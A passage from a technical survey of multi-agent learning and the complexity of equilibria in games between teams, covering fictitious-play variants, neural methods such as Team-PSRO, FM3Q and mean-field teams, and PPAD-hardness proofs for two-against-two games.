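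In another, Team-FP and Independent Team-FP both came close to a TNE, while smoothed fictitious play and multiplicative weights (OMWU without the forecast) did not. The comparison shows that independent learners do not coordinate by accident. The two older rules may still have found a Nash equilibrium, since in GMP, for instance, the Nash equilibrium has a team-Nash gap of ω.

With three teams of three, a team learned much faster against opponents with fixed strategies than against opponents who were also learning. Final gaps were smaller at τ = 0.1 than at 0.15 or 0.2. Independent Team-FP converged much faster with δ = 0.5 than with δ = 0.2.

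Donmez and colleagues also tried a larger game with three teams of nine agents each, in which an agent's payoff depended only on agents up to two links away in a network. The game has 2²⁷ (about 134 million) joint actions, and the gap shrank at a similar rate. Each agent needs beliefs only about the opponents who affect its payoff, so no agent has to store a distribution over all 134 million joint actions.

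Donmez and colleagues' applied example is an airport with six gates, where one security chief faces three intruders who decide separately. The chief can defend a gate at a cost. Each intruder attacks a gate or stays idle, gaining at an undefended gate and losing at a defended one. The gap again approached 0, and they conclude that planners should treat uncoordinated attackers as a single decision maker. The simulation supports this sensible precaution only for attackers who can see one another's choices and try many thousands of times, and real intruders rarely have so many attempts.

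The rule also converged in some games that the theorem does not cover. One was a general-sum game between a team of three and a single agent with two actions. In another, two teams had identical potentials instead of opposite ones. A third was a ten-step Markov game between two teams of two, in which agents keep separate beliefs for each state and step and use their estimate of each joint action's total future reward as its payoff. Donmez and colleagues do not prove convergence for this extension to Markov games.

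### Average play and the next move

The theorem concerns averages over many rounds, and a team that looks unpredictable on average may be very predictable from one round to the next. In the balanced three-pennies game, the team takes about 300 rounds on average to get from both playing heads to both playing tails.

In Team-FP only one teammate revises per round, so the teammates never switch from both showing heads to both showing tails in a single round. An adversary who has noticed this can beat the team almost every time by showing the opposite of the side on which the teammates last matched. The team can then win only in a round that follows a mismatch, and at τ = 0.1 such rounds occur less than 1% of the time.

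Independent Team-FP can do no better than independent mixing against such an adversary. The teammates use the last round as a shared signal, but the adversary has seen it too. Given what everyone has seen, the teammates randomise separately, so an adversary who knows their rule can keep their chance of winning at or below 1/4 in every round. *Dicey Games* reached the same conclusion about public signals in general.

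The theorem is still correct, because it assumes that opponents either follow Team-FP or never change their strategy, and the adversary in this example does neither. Related work suggests that such opponents are a realistic worry. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose behaviour depends only on how often an opponent has played each action. It defines the deception bonus as the extra payoff an opponent can get by misleading such a learner instead of playing the best fixed mixed strategy. Even approximating the payoff of the best deception is NP-hard against a standard learning rule. Naive Q-learners estimate the value of each action from experience, and *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) shows how an opponent who knows their algorithm can steer those estimates. Team-FP agents also rely on counts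 of their opponents' past actions, so an opponent could try to mislead them in the same way.

Another limitation is speed. Donmez and colleagues prove no convergence rate, partly because even ordinary fictitious play has only rough rate results and some discouraging examples. A lower temperature tightens the bound but slows coordination, because teammates need occasional mistakes to leave an inferior joint action. Suppose the teammates believe that the adversary shows heads 60% of the time, but both currently show tails. At τ = 0.1, they need about 110 rounds on average to both switch to heads. At τ = 0.05, they eventually earn 0.596 instead of 0.574, but the same switch takes about 6,000 rounds.

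The bound that Maddux and colleagues prove for log-linear learning grows much faster as τ falls, in proportion to e^(4/τ) when potentials lie between 0 and 1 and each player has at least four actions. Halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by more than 10¹⁷. They also note that the time must grow exponentially with the number of players in the worst case, since finding the highest potential is NP-hard in general.

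The rule needs more information than the gradient methods, whose agents see only their own payoff vectors. Team-FP agents must know their own payoff functions, see their teammates' last actions, and see which actions each opposing team played together. Separate averages for each opponent may not be enough, because they don't show whether teammates' coins match. If two teammates' coins always matched, an opponent who tracked only their separate averages might give a match even odds when it is certain.

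### Related learning rules

Several related methods relax these requirements, but none comes with a proof for teams whose payoffs are opposite.

The logit-Q rule from 2023 is for a single team, with no opposing team, in a game with states. The team's members use log-linear learning in each state, treating their estimates of long-run value as payoffs, and their estimated play approaches the best the team can do.

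Sayin (2025), in *Balancing anarchy and efficiency*, applies Team-FP to several teams and proves that it converges to an equilibrium between them. However, all the teams' incentives follow one common potential function, so their interests are not opposed. In such a game, letting some players form teams never lowers the value of the worst equilibrium.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) allows a small amount of communication. Agents see the state and their own rewards, try out strategies at random, and each broadcast one bit, "content" or "discontent". An agent always signals discontent if it could gain more than a set tolerance by switching strategies. Otherwise, it signals content with a probability that rises with its payoff.

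In the game where teammates earn 3 for two tails and 1 for two heads, suitable settings make both agents always signal content after two tails. After two heads, each signals content only a quarter of the time, so both do so 1/16 of the time. After a mismatch, both signal discontent. Each agent later commits to tails, the action that most often led both to signal content. The total shortfall from the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time.

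*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) extends the method to repeated games in which agents can reach only some of the others and links sometimes fail. Agents pass on time-stamped tables of recent signals and take a majority vote over several versions of the same information.

This approach does not suit opposing teams. It looks for the equilibrium with the highest total welfare among those in which nobody randomises. GMP has no equilibrium without randomisation when ω is below 1, and the total payoff of two equal-sized teams with opposite payoffs is always 0, so no outcome has higher welfare than another. Rivals whose interests are only partly opposed may end up colluding. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study agents who explore less when they are doing well. Under suitable conditions,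 every outcome that persists in their model of firms choosing output gives each firm more than the usual competitive profit.

The rule that needs the least information is the actor-dual-critic method in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026). Each agent sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. It keeps a fast estimate of the value of each action, which adjusts as the other agents change, and a slower estimate of the long-run value of each state. It updates its strategy at a speed between the two.

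The same rule provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players share one payoff. The error is proportional to how often agents explore. But the three-pennies game has both teammates and an opponent, so neither proof covers it.

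## Large teams trained with neural networks (2019–2026)

Many of the learning rules described so far keep a separate number for each action, and in games with states they need a list of these numbers for every state. This is impractical in a football simulation or a video game, where play almost never reaches the same state twice. Researchers instead use a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, to turn what an agent observes into action probabilities, and they tune those numbers by trial and error. The polynomial guarantees for policy gradients against a single adversary assume a table of probabilities, so they do not carry over to neural networks.

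Researchers measure how easily someone could beat a finished team by the exploitability of a pair of strategies, which for two teams with opposite payoffs is the same as the team-Nash gap. Nobody can compute a best reply in a very large game, so researchers train an opponent and see how well it does. The true best reply may do better, so the measured exploitability can be too low.

### Capture the flag

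Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only its own screen, learned independently of its teammates, and could not communicate with them outside the game.

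An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, so it is hard to tell from the final result which of them helped. Agents that trained on match results alone learned nothing. Each agent therefore had an internal reward, with its own weight for each of 13 game events, such as picking up a flag.

Thirty agents trained in parallel in two-against-two matches. The matchmaking favoured players of similar skill, and every match used a new random map. Occasionally, a weak agent received a copy of a stronger agent's network and internal reward, with random changes of 20% to a few of the copied settings. Over 450,000 games, this process favoured internal rewards that led to wins.

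Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play *Capture the Flag*. In a tournament with 40 human players, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, so the researchers also trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against the delayed agents.

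Each of these agents learns to win against the current population, which keeps changing, rather than to reach an equilibrium. Nobody computed their exploitability, but Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. On one fixed map that the agents had not seen in training, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and talked to each other to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

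The testers could study those routes because they faced the same two agents in every game. A team that secretly drew its plan from a varied pool before each game would be harder to study.

### Team-PSRO

McAleer, Farina and colleagues, in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, published in 2023, build such a pool. They point out that the capture-the-flag method has no basis in game theory, so there is no reason to expect it to reach a TMECor, the solution for teammates who share a secret signal before play. Their method extends Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a technique for two-player games. It grows a pool of joint plans for each team, much as Celli and Gatti's algorithm does for a single team. In every round, it plays all of one team's plans against all of the other's, solves the resulting table of average payoffs as a two-player zero-sum game, and adds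 each team's joint best reply to the other's mixture. The procedure stops when neither team can find a better reply. In GMP, with exact best replies and one plan each to begin with, it takes three rounds:

| Round | A's pool | B's pool | Solution of the table | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both heads | Both tails | A loses 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Both heads, both tails | Both tails | A plays both tails and wins 1 | 2 |
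| 3 | Both heads, both tails | Both heads, both tails | Each team plays its two plans half the time, for a payoff of 0 | 0 |

As with Farina's sealed envelopes, the teammates have to draw the plan together.

With exact best replies, the procedure must end at a TMECor because there are finitely many joint plans. In the worst case it has to add all of them, and nobody has proved a convergence rate. Computing exact best replies is also intractable in general. McAleer and colleagues report that the best exact methods can handle games with a few tens of thousands of terminal sequences (roughly, complete lines of play), and they train the reply with cooperative reinforcement learning in larger games. During training, a "critic" network takes every teammate's observations as input and estimates how well the team is doing. During play, each member acts on its own observations, without the critic.

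A variant called Team-PSRO Mix-and-Match also lets a member combine a policy from one joint plan with a teammate's policy from another. Ten joint plans for a team of two then yield 100 combinations without further training. In GMP, the extra combinations are all mismatches, which the solution does not use.

In Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to compute exact best responses, Team-PSRO converged to a TMECor after very few rounds. In Google Research Football, a much larger simulated game, the neural version beat agents trained by playing against themselves, and Mix-and-Match did better than plain Team-PSRO. The football result is weaker evidence, since beating one kind of opponent does not show that a team is hard to exploit.

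*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) notes that training a reply for the whole team at once becomes impractical as teams grow. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proposes Sequential PSRO, in which teammates update one after another and no update lowers the team's reward. The method is designed to find a restricted form of correlated equilibrium between the teams. Steady improvement alone can still miss the best joint plan, as in the earlier example where teammates stay at two heads although two tails would give a higher reward.

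### FM3Q

Another way to handle large teams is to split the team's decision into individual ones. *FM3Q* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a joint Q-function, which gives the expected total future reward for every combination of actions in a state. With two teams of three agents and five actions per agent, this function has 15,625 entries per state, while separate Q-functions for each agent would have 30 in total.

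For the individual functions to be enough, each agent's favourite action has to be its part of the joint minimax choice. Hu and colleagues call this the individual-global-minimax principle. It requires that

min over b of max over a of Q(a, b) = max over a of min over b of Q(a, b),

where a and b are the two teams' joint actions, and that every agent can find its part by maximising its own Q-function. To enforce this, a "mixing" network combines the individual values into the joint one. Its output can never fall when the value of a member of A rises, and can never rise when the value of a member of B does.

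The condition is very restrictive because a and b are pure actions, so the game must have a saddle point without randomisation in every state. In the three-pennies game, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. In GMP, they are ω and −ω.

The mixing network also cannot represent the payoffs of some simple cooperative games. Suppose two teammates earn 1 if their coins match. The second player's heads must have a higher value than tails when the first shows heads, and a lower value when the first shows tails. If the second player has one fixed value for each side, those values cannot meet both conditions.

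Hu and colleagues prove that, under the principle, repeated updates converge to the best Q-function for deterministic play. Each update multiplies the largest possible error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.99, 69 updates are enough to halve it. The proof allows any functions that satisfy the principle, a larger class than the mixing network can represent.

The experiments with FM3Q used a version of Pong in which two teammates push the same paddle, a three-against-three contest to get close to a target, and a simulated two-against-two robot battle. Against scripted opponents in these games, FM3Q scored about 0.95, 30 and 0.7, and the best of the other methods scored 0.8, 20 and 0.55. It also needed less than half as much play to reach a moderate score.

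Hu and colleagues measured exploitability by training new opponents against saved copies of each team and recording how much those opponents gained. The gain against FM3Q became very small, lower than against PSRO and self-play. It may be small only because these games reward unpredictability less than the coin games do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their deterministic agents may be unable to reach a Nash equilibrium when it requires mixing.

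### Mean-field teams

Very large teams can be easier to analyse if their members are interchangeable. In a mean-field team game, an agent's next state depends on its current state, its action, and how each team is distributed over the possible states. The reward depends only on the two teams' distributions, so it does not matter which agents are in which states.

In *Zero-Sum Games between Mean-Field Teams*, Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras assume that every agent sees its own state and how both teams are spread across the states. Like Kartik and colleagues, they replace each team with a fictitious coordinator. Their coordinator sees only the two spreads and announces a rule that assigns action probabilities to each state. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every member can work out the same rule from the spreads. With infinitely many agents, chance averages out and the spreads evolve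 predictably, so the problem becomes a zero-sum game between the two coordinators.

This game may still lack a single value. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions*, show that it has an equilibrium if the reward is concave in the maximising team's spread and convex in the other team's, and if each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action.

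GMP shows how the reward condition can fail. Let a and b be the leanings towards heads of two infinitely large teams, with the payoff that GMP gives when teammates play alike,

u = ab + (ω/2)(a² − b²).

The term in a² is convex, so the condition fails. A's maxmin value is −ω/2 and its minmax value is ω/2, as in the four-player game. The gap between these values remains when the teams are larger.

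When the two values differ, Jeloka and colleagues aim for the best guarantee a team can have when it commits first. They require all members of a team to use the same policy. This is a serious handicap for two agents who need to go to different places, since they will often choose the same one, but the handicap shrinks as teams grow. If 100 agents each toss a fair coin to choose between two places, they split almost evenly, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. For 10,000 agents the error is half a point. Jeloka and colleagues prove that the shared policy loses at most a constant multiple of 1/√N compared with the best guarantee that separate policies could achieve, where N is the size of the smaller team. This holds even if the opponents use different policies from one another.

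Their algorithm, MF-MAPPO, trains one policy network per team and a critic whose only input is the two spreads, so neither network grows with the team. They tested it on a version of rock-paper-scissors with a known solution. In each step, an agent at rock, paper or scissors either stays or moves to the next position. When one team starts at rock and the other at paper, the game's value is −1/3. MF-MAPPO averaged −0.331 after a little over two hours of training, and the teams' spreads followed the equilibrium path. An earlier method, DDPG-MFTG, averaged 3.774 after nearly 61 hours.

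In a battlefield game with 100 agents per side, Blue tries to reach target cells and Red tries to block it. Jeloka and colleagues played Blue teams from five methods against Red teams from the same five. The MF-MAPPO Blue team scored between 76 and 86 across the five Red teams, while the best of the other Blue teams against each Red team scored between 62 and 77. One Blue team feinted towards one target before switching to another, although all its members followed the same policy. Tournaments like this rank the methods but do not measure how exploitable they are.

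Agents on a real battlefield would rarely see the whole opposing team. Jeloka and colleagues therefore let neighbours share estimates of how the opponents are spread out, which each agent corrects using what it can see. They prove that the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the estimation error, apart from a term that shrinks like 1/√N. In their experiment, the average loss fell from 4.97 with five rounds of exchange to 4.53 with twelve, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is only weak support.

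### Opponents who know more

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, July 2026) studies a capture-the-flag game on a network in which Blue does not know where Red's flag is. In one version, three Blue agents face two Red agents, and the flag is at the end of one of three corridors. In the usual solution, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, Blue maximises its average payoff under a forecast of where the flag is likely to be. Red knows the true location and may exploit Blue's reliance on the forecast.

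A simplified game without defenders shows the alternatives. Blue searches one of three places and wins if the flag is there. The forecast probabilities for the three places are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but the true probabilities are 0, 0.05 and 0.95.

| Blue's plan | Where Blue searches | Chance of winning if the forecast is right | Chance of winning after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | Always the first place | 60% | 0% |
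| Minimise the worst regret over all places | Each place a third of the time | 33% | 33% |
| Minimise the worst regret over likely places | First and third, half the time each | 45% | 47.5% |

Regret here is how much more Blue could have earned if it had known the location. The last plan corresponds to what Aggarwal and How call a probabilistically robust minimax-regret equilibrium (PR-MRE). It assumes that unlikely places stay unlikely, but that the probabilities of the others can change in any way.

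Regret differs from worst-case payoff when some flags are harder to capture than others. Suppose the flag is in one of two places, and Blue always wins if it searches the first and the flag is there, but wins only 20% of the time if it searches the second and the flag is there. Blue maximises its worst-case payoff by searching the second place five times out of six, but minimises its worst-case regret by searching it only once in six.

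Aggarwal and How prove that a PR-MRE exists if, for every flag location, Blue's expected payoff is concave in its own strategy and convex in Red's. This condition holds for teams that mix jointly but can fail for teams that mix independently, as it does in GMP. To find approximate solutions in larger games, they build a pool of policies by training best replies, as in PSRO, and choose the mixture by solving a simplified version of the regret problem. In their experiments, the resulting teams did substantially better in the worst case over flag locations than teams trained for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This comparison is the only evidence for the trained teams, since the theorem covers exact solutions.

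### Small solved games as a guide

*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras, July 2026) uses no neural networks. In its games, pursuers on a map try to catch evaders before they reach an exit. The method aims for a TNE, so teammates have to be able to randomize jointly.

On a map of 200 locations, the full game has about 14 billion states. Kumar and colleagues instead solve two small games exactly: one pursuer against one evader, and two pursuers against one. The larger takes about six and a half hours to solve. During play, the pursuers look up to four moves ahead, using the small games' solutions to choose which moves to examine. To evaluate a position at the end of the search, the algorithm divides the agents into small groups and adds up the groups' known values. Each decision takes about half a second.

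Their main tests had one evader. They measured the pursuers' worst case by trying every path the evader could take to reach an exit in time and recording the lowest average score. A score of 1 means the pursuers always win.

| Map | Evader's path | Small games only | MT-PSRO | NSGZero | Tree search with small games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder grid | Worst of the shortest paths | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
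| Harder grid | Worst of all paths | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Scotland Yard, 200 locations | Worst of the shortest paths | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Scotland Yard, 200 locations | Worst of all paths | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Atlanta, 151 locations | Worst of the shortest paths | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Atlanta, 151 locations | Worst of all paths | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

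The neural methods MT-PSRO and NSGZero were trained against evaders that take shortest paths. They did very well against such evaders on the two city maps but very badly when the evader took a detour. Removing the two-against-one game, which coordinates the pursuers, lowered the tree search's worst-case score on the Scotland Yard map from 0.73 to 0.15.

Even this worst case is too favourable to the pursuers, because the evader follows a fixed path whatever they do. On the harder grid, the tree-search pursuers' score fell from 0.46 in the worst case to 0.07 against an evader that also used tree search. Pursuers that relied on the small games alone scored 0.15 against the same evader.

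## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium between teams (2021–2026)

None of the neural methods for large teams guarantees a Nash equilibrium within a reasonable time. In June 2026, two groups of researchers separately proved that no method can do so for every game between two teams whose members mix independently, even when each team has only two players. Both proofs assume a widely believed conjecture about computation.

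### Searching for something that must exist

NP-hardness suits questions whose answer may be no, such as whether a network has a valid three-colouring. It suits the search for a Nash equilibrium less well, because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. For problems that always have a solution, computer scientists use complexity classes based on why the solution must exist.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1994 as a class of search problems in which a solution must exist because a line that starts somewhere must stop somewhere. Its model problem, End-of-the-Line, has a network of 2^N nodes, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two short programs compute the nodes before and after any node. Given a node with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another node where a line starts or stops. Following the arrows always works, but with N = 100 the line may have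 more than 10³⁰ nodes.

In problems in the class PLS (polynomial local search), every point has a score and some neighbours, and the task is to find a point that no neighbour beats. Such a point exists because repeatedly moving to a better neighbour must eventually stop. Teammates without an opponent search in this way when they take turns improving their shared payoff. In a large game, they may need exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

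CLS (continuous local search) is the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. A typical example is finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops.

A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. The conjecture mentioned above is that PPAD contains problems outside P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. Researchers also believe that CLS is strictly smaller than PPAD, so PPAD-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than CLS-hardness.

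Hardness results also depend on the required precision ε. If n is the size of the game, an inverse polynomial precision such as 1/n² is 0.0001 for n = 100, whereas the exponentially small precision 2^(−n) is about 10⁻³⁰. An FPTAS has a running time polynomial in 1/ε, so it is fast at inverse polynomial precision but can take exponential time at exponentially small precision. A hardness proof at inverse polynomial precision therefore rules out an FPTAS, unless the class for which the problem is hard lies within P, but a proof that needs exponentially small ε does not.

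### One adversary, or several who do not interact

Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2021 that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete when many players share one payoff. Adding a second team whose choices have no effect turns such a game into a game between two teams, so finding an equilibrium between two teams is at least as hard. The proof needs many players, since a small team without an opponent can always find an equilibrium by looking up the highest payoff in its table.

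In 2023, the paper that introduced GradientDescentMax showed that computing an equilibrium between a team and one adversary is in CLS, using the team's guarantee as the score. The problem was then known to be CLS-complete for large teams, but its difficulty for two teammates remained open.

Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan next studied polymatrix games, whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions. They proved that finding an equilibrium between two teams is CLS-hard, and that it is CLS-complete when the members of one team do not interact with one another. In that case the payoff contains no products of those members' probabilities, so it is linear in all of them together, just as it is linear in the probabilities of a single adversary.

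Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an equilibrium is also CLS-complete when a team of two plays against one opponent. They started from another CLS-complete problem, which is to find an equilibrium where two players use the same strategy in a game with a shared payoff that does not change if they swap actions. For example, if the players win when one chooses heads and the other tails, "heads, tails" is an equilibrium, but the only one in which they use the same strategy is for each to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

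The proof adds an adversary who penalizes the two teammates for playing differently. The adversary can either collect a fixed sum or bet that one teammate plays a certain action more often than the other, which wins the difference in probability multiplied by a large number. If the teammates' strategies differ noticeably, betting wins more, but either teammate can then reduce its winnings to zero by copying the other. In equilibrium the teammates therefore play almost alike, the adversary almost never bets, and the teammates face nearly the same incentives as in the original game.

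Anagnostides and colleagues also found a game between two teammates and one adversary, each with two actions, whose only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities. One teammate plays their first action with probability (3 − √3)/6, or about 0.21. They proved that, in a game of two against one, it is NP-hard to tell whether all approximate equilibria lie close together or some lie far apart.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out two questions that the CLS-hardness results left open for games between two full teams. Computing a Nash equilibrium in these games is in PPAD, which is probably larger than CLS, so the problem could be harder than those results show. The hardness proofs also needed exponentially small precision, so they did not rule out an FPTAS, which exists when a team plays against one adversary.

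### Opposed players cannot imitate each other

A game between two teams is a special case of min-max optimisation, in which one side chooses a list of numbers x to make a function f(x, y) small and the other chooses y to make it large. At an approximate stationary point, neither side can improve f at more than a small rate by changing its own numbers. In a team game, f is the payoff, and x and y are the probabilities with which the players choose their actions. The payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities, so approximate stationary points correspond to approximate Nash equilibria.

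Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding stationary points in min-max optimization is PPAD-hard when the constraints link the minimizing variables x to the maximizing variables y, for instance by forcing them to stay close. Games between teams have no such constraints, since what one team may play never depends on what the other plays. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even without such constraints, when each variable can take any value between 0 and 1.

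Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria usually make one player imitate another. This is difficult when the players have opposite objectives, because if one gains by getting closer, the other gains by getting away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore stored a bit in the size of the gap between x and y, which could be small or large. Their function f contained a small circuit, which made it much more complicated than the payoff of a team game, so their theorem did not yet cover teams.

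### A circuit hidden in a team game

In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-against-two games is PPAD-complete at inverse polynomial precision. Their proof translates an End-of-the-Line problem into two other PPAD-hard problems, PureCircuit and LinVI, and builds a team game that contains both. Every approximate equilibrium of the game gives a solution to at least one of them, and either solution is enough to solve the original problem.

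A solution to PureCircuit assigns each node of a circuit the value 0, 1 or undetermined. A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. Otherwise its output can be any of the three values. A PURIFY gate must copy an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs. If its input is undetermined, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

The circuit may contain loops, which make it hard to solve. Suppose a PURIFY gate copies node w to nodes u and v, and a NOR gate computes w from u and v. If w is 0, both copies are 0, so the NOR gate requires w to be 1. If w is 1, both copies are 1, so the gate requires w to be 0. So w must be undetermined, and one solution is u = 0 with v undetermined.

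LinVI, short for linear variational inequality, is the problem of finding a list z of n numbers between 0 and 1, given a matrix D and a list c. Wherever an entry of Dz + c is clearly positive, the matching entry of z must be close to 0, and wherever it is clearly negative, close to 1. Matching pennies fits this form. If z₁ and z₂ are the players' probabilities of heads, the entries of Dz + c are z₂ − 1/2 and 1/2 − z₁, and the only exact solution is z₁ = z₂ = 1/2.

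For every circuit node, the minimising team controls a long list of numbers x and the maximising team controls a list y of the same length. The lists encode the node's value, which is 0 if the sum of the squared differences between their entries is at most 3n, 1 if it is at least 3n + 1, and undetermined in between.

The squared gap (x − y)² contains x², but a player's expected payoff has to be linear in their own probabilities. Another member of each team therefore holds a duplicate list, x′ or y′, and the product (x − y)(x′ − y′) replaces the square. A COPY gadget keeps x close to x′ and y close to y′. As with the adversary's bets in the two-against-one proof, a member of the opposing team bets on any difference between a list and its duplicate, and the two players who hold them remove the difference by matching each other.

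For each NOR gate with inputs u and v, the NOR gadget gives the maximising team a player with three actions. V_u and V_v are the gaps at the two inputs, K is a large constant, and the link is a payoff term between −K/100 and K/100.

| Action | Payoff | If both inputs are 0 | If u is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(V_u − 3n − 1/2) | At most −K/2 | At least K/2 |
| 2 | K(V_v − 3n − 1/2) | At most −K/2 | Depends on v |
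| 3 | The link | At least −K/100 | At most K/100 |

The player almost always chooses action 3 if both inputs are 0 and almost never does if either is 1. The probability of action 3 is the gate's output, so the gate computes NOR.

The PURIFY gadget uses two players on the maximising team, each with an "on" and an "off" action. The first turns on when the input gap exceeds roughly 3n + 1/4, and the second when it exceeds roughly 3n + 3/4. Both are off for an input of 0 and on for an input of 1. For an undetermined input, the first is firmly on if the gap is at least 3n + 1/2, and the second is firmly off if the gap is smaller than that. So at least one output always has a definite value.

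The signal from a gate must now set the gap at its output node. One difficulty is interference from the gates that read that node. They add a term Δ(x − y)(x′ − y′) to the payoff, which rewards the teams for changing the node's gap, and Δ depends on play elsewhere in the circuit.

The proof deals with this by storing every node in n¹⁶ copies and adding a different offset M to Δ in each copy, with the offsets evenly spaced from negative to positive. Either team can close the gap in a copy by matching the other. The minimising team gains by doing so where Δ + M is clearly positive, and the maximising team gains where it is clearly negative. When the signal is 0, the offset almost exactly cancels Δ in only about two copies, where neither team clearly gains by closing the gap. These copies contribute at most 2n to the total gap, which therefore stays below 3n.

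A signal of 1 switches on the link, which is the sum of (Dx′ + c) · (x − y) over all copies. The link dominates in the many copies where Δ + M is small. If x and y agree in such a copy, the maximising team gains by moving y, unless x′ solves LinVI. So if no copy contains a solution to LinVI, there is a gap between x and y in each of these copies, and the gaps add up to more than 3n + 1.

To decode an equilibrium, one checks every copy for a LinVI solution. If there is none, the gaps give a valid solution to PureCircuit.

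### From cubic payoffs to four players

The construction so far multiplies three probabilities from the same team, for example those of the NOR player, y and y′. A team of two cannot produce such a product. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore rewrite every product of three numbers as a sum of cubes:

xyz = [(x + y + z)³ − (x + y)³ − (x + z)³ − (y + z)³ + x³ + y³ + z³]/6.

After rescaling, each cube has the form t³ with t between 0 and 1. This curve lies above its own tangents, and the highest tangent at t is one that touches the curve near t. An extra player on the maximising team chooses a point p from a grid and receives the value at t of the tangent drawn at p. (If the cube has a negative coefficient, the extra player belongs to the minimising team.) For t = 0.62 and a grid with steps of 0.1, the best choices are:

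| Point p | Value of the tangent at t | Slope of the tangent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.238 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.225 | 1.47 |
| The curve t³ itself | 0.238 | 1.15 |

The player chooses 0.6. The slope matters because it determines everyone else's incentives. A finer grid brings this slope as close to the true one as the proof requires. Each term in the payoff now multiplies only two probabilities, the extra player's and one of those in t, so the game is polymatrix.

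This replacement cannot be exact because, as Bernasconi and colleagues note, quadratic problems always have a rational solution, while some cubic ones have only irrational solutions. Their proof approximates the slope with a staircase. Many two-action players each compare t with a different threshold, and each player who switches on adds a step. The error is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

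In the last stage, four players stand in for all the others. The trick resembles a lawyer who represents many clients. Each of the four picks a client and then an action for that client, so one large probability distribution encodes the strategies of a whole team. Two problems arise:

- Clients on the same team may interact, and a single lawyer cannot multiply two of their own probabilities. Each team therefore has two lawyers who represent the same clients, and a COPY gadget keeps them consistent.
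- A lawyer might act only for the clients who bring the highest payoff. A side game of hide-and-seek prevents this. An opponent guesses which client the lawyer is representing and wins a large amount if the guess is right, so the lawyer gives every client almost equal probability.

The four players run these side games as well. On each team, one lawyer places the COPY bets and the other does the guessing.

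The concurrent proof by Bernasconi and colleagues does not use duplicate lawyers. They first give each original player a chain of copies, so that nobody interacts with more than three others, at most one of them a teammate. They then split each team into two groups so that no two players in the same group interact, and one lawyer represents each group. As an intermediate step, they also prove that two-team polymatrix games are PPAD-hard even if every player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. The two-team case had been open since 2011, when Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved PPAD-hardness for three teams.

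The table gives the difficulty of finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in each kind of game.

| Game | Complexity | Precision in the hardness proof | Can an FPTAS exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time, by linear programming | None | Not needed |
| Many teammates, no opponent (2021) | CLS-complete | Exponentially small | Yes, gradient ascent |
| Many against one (2023) | CLS-complete | Exponentially small | Yes |
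| A team against adversaries who do not interact, polymatrix (2024) | CLS-complete | Exponentially small | Yes |
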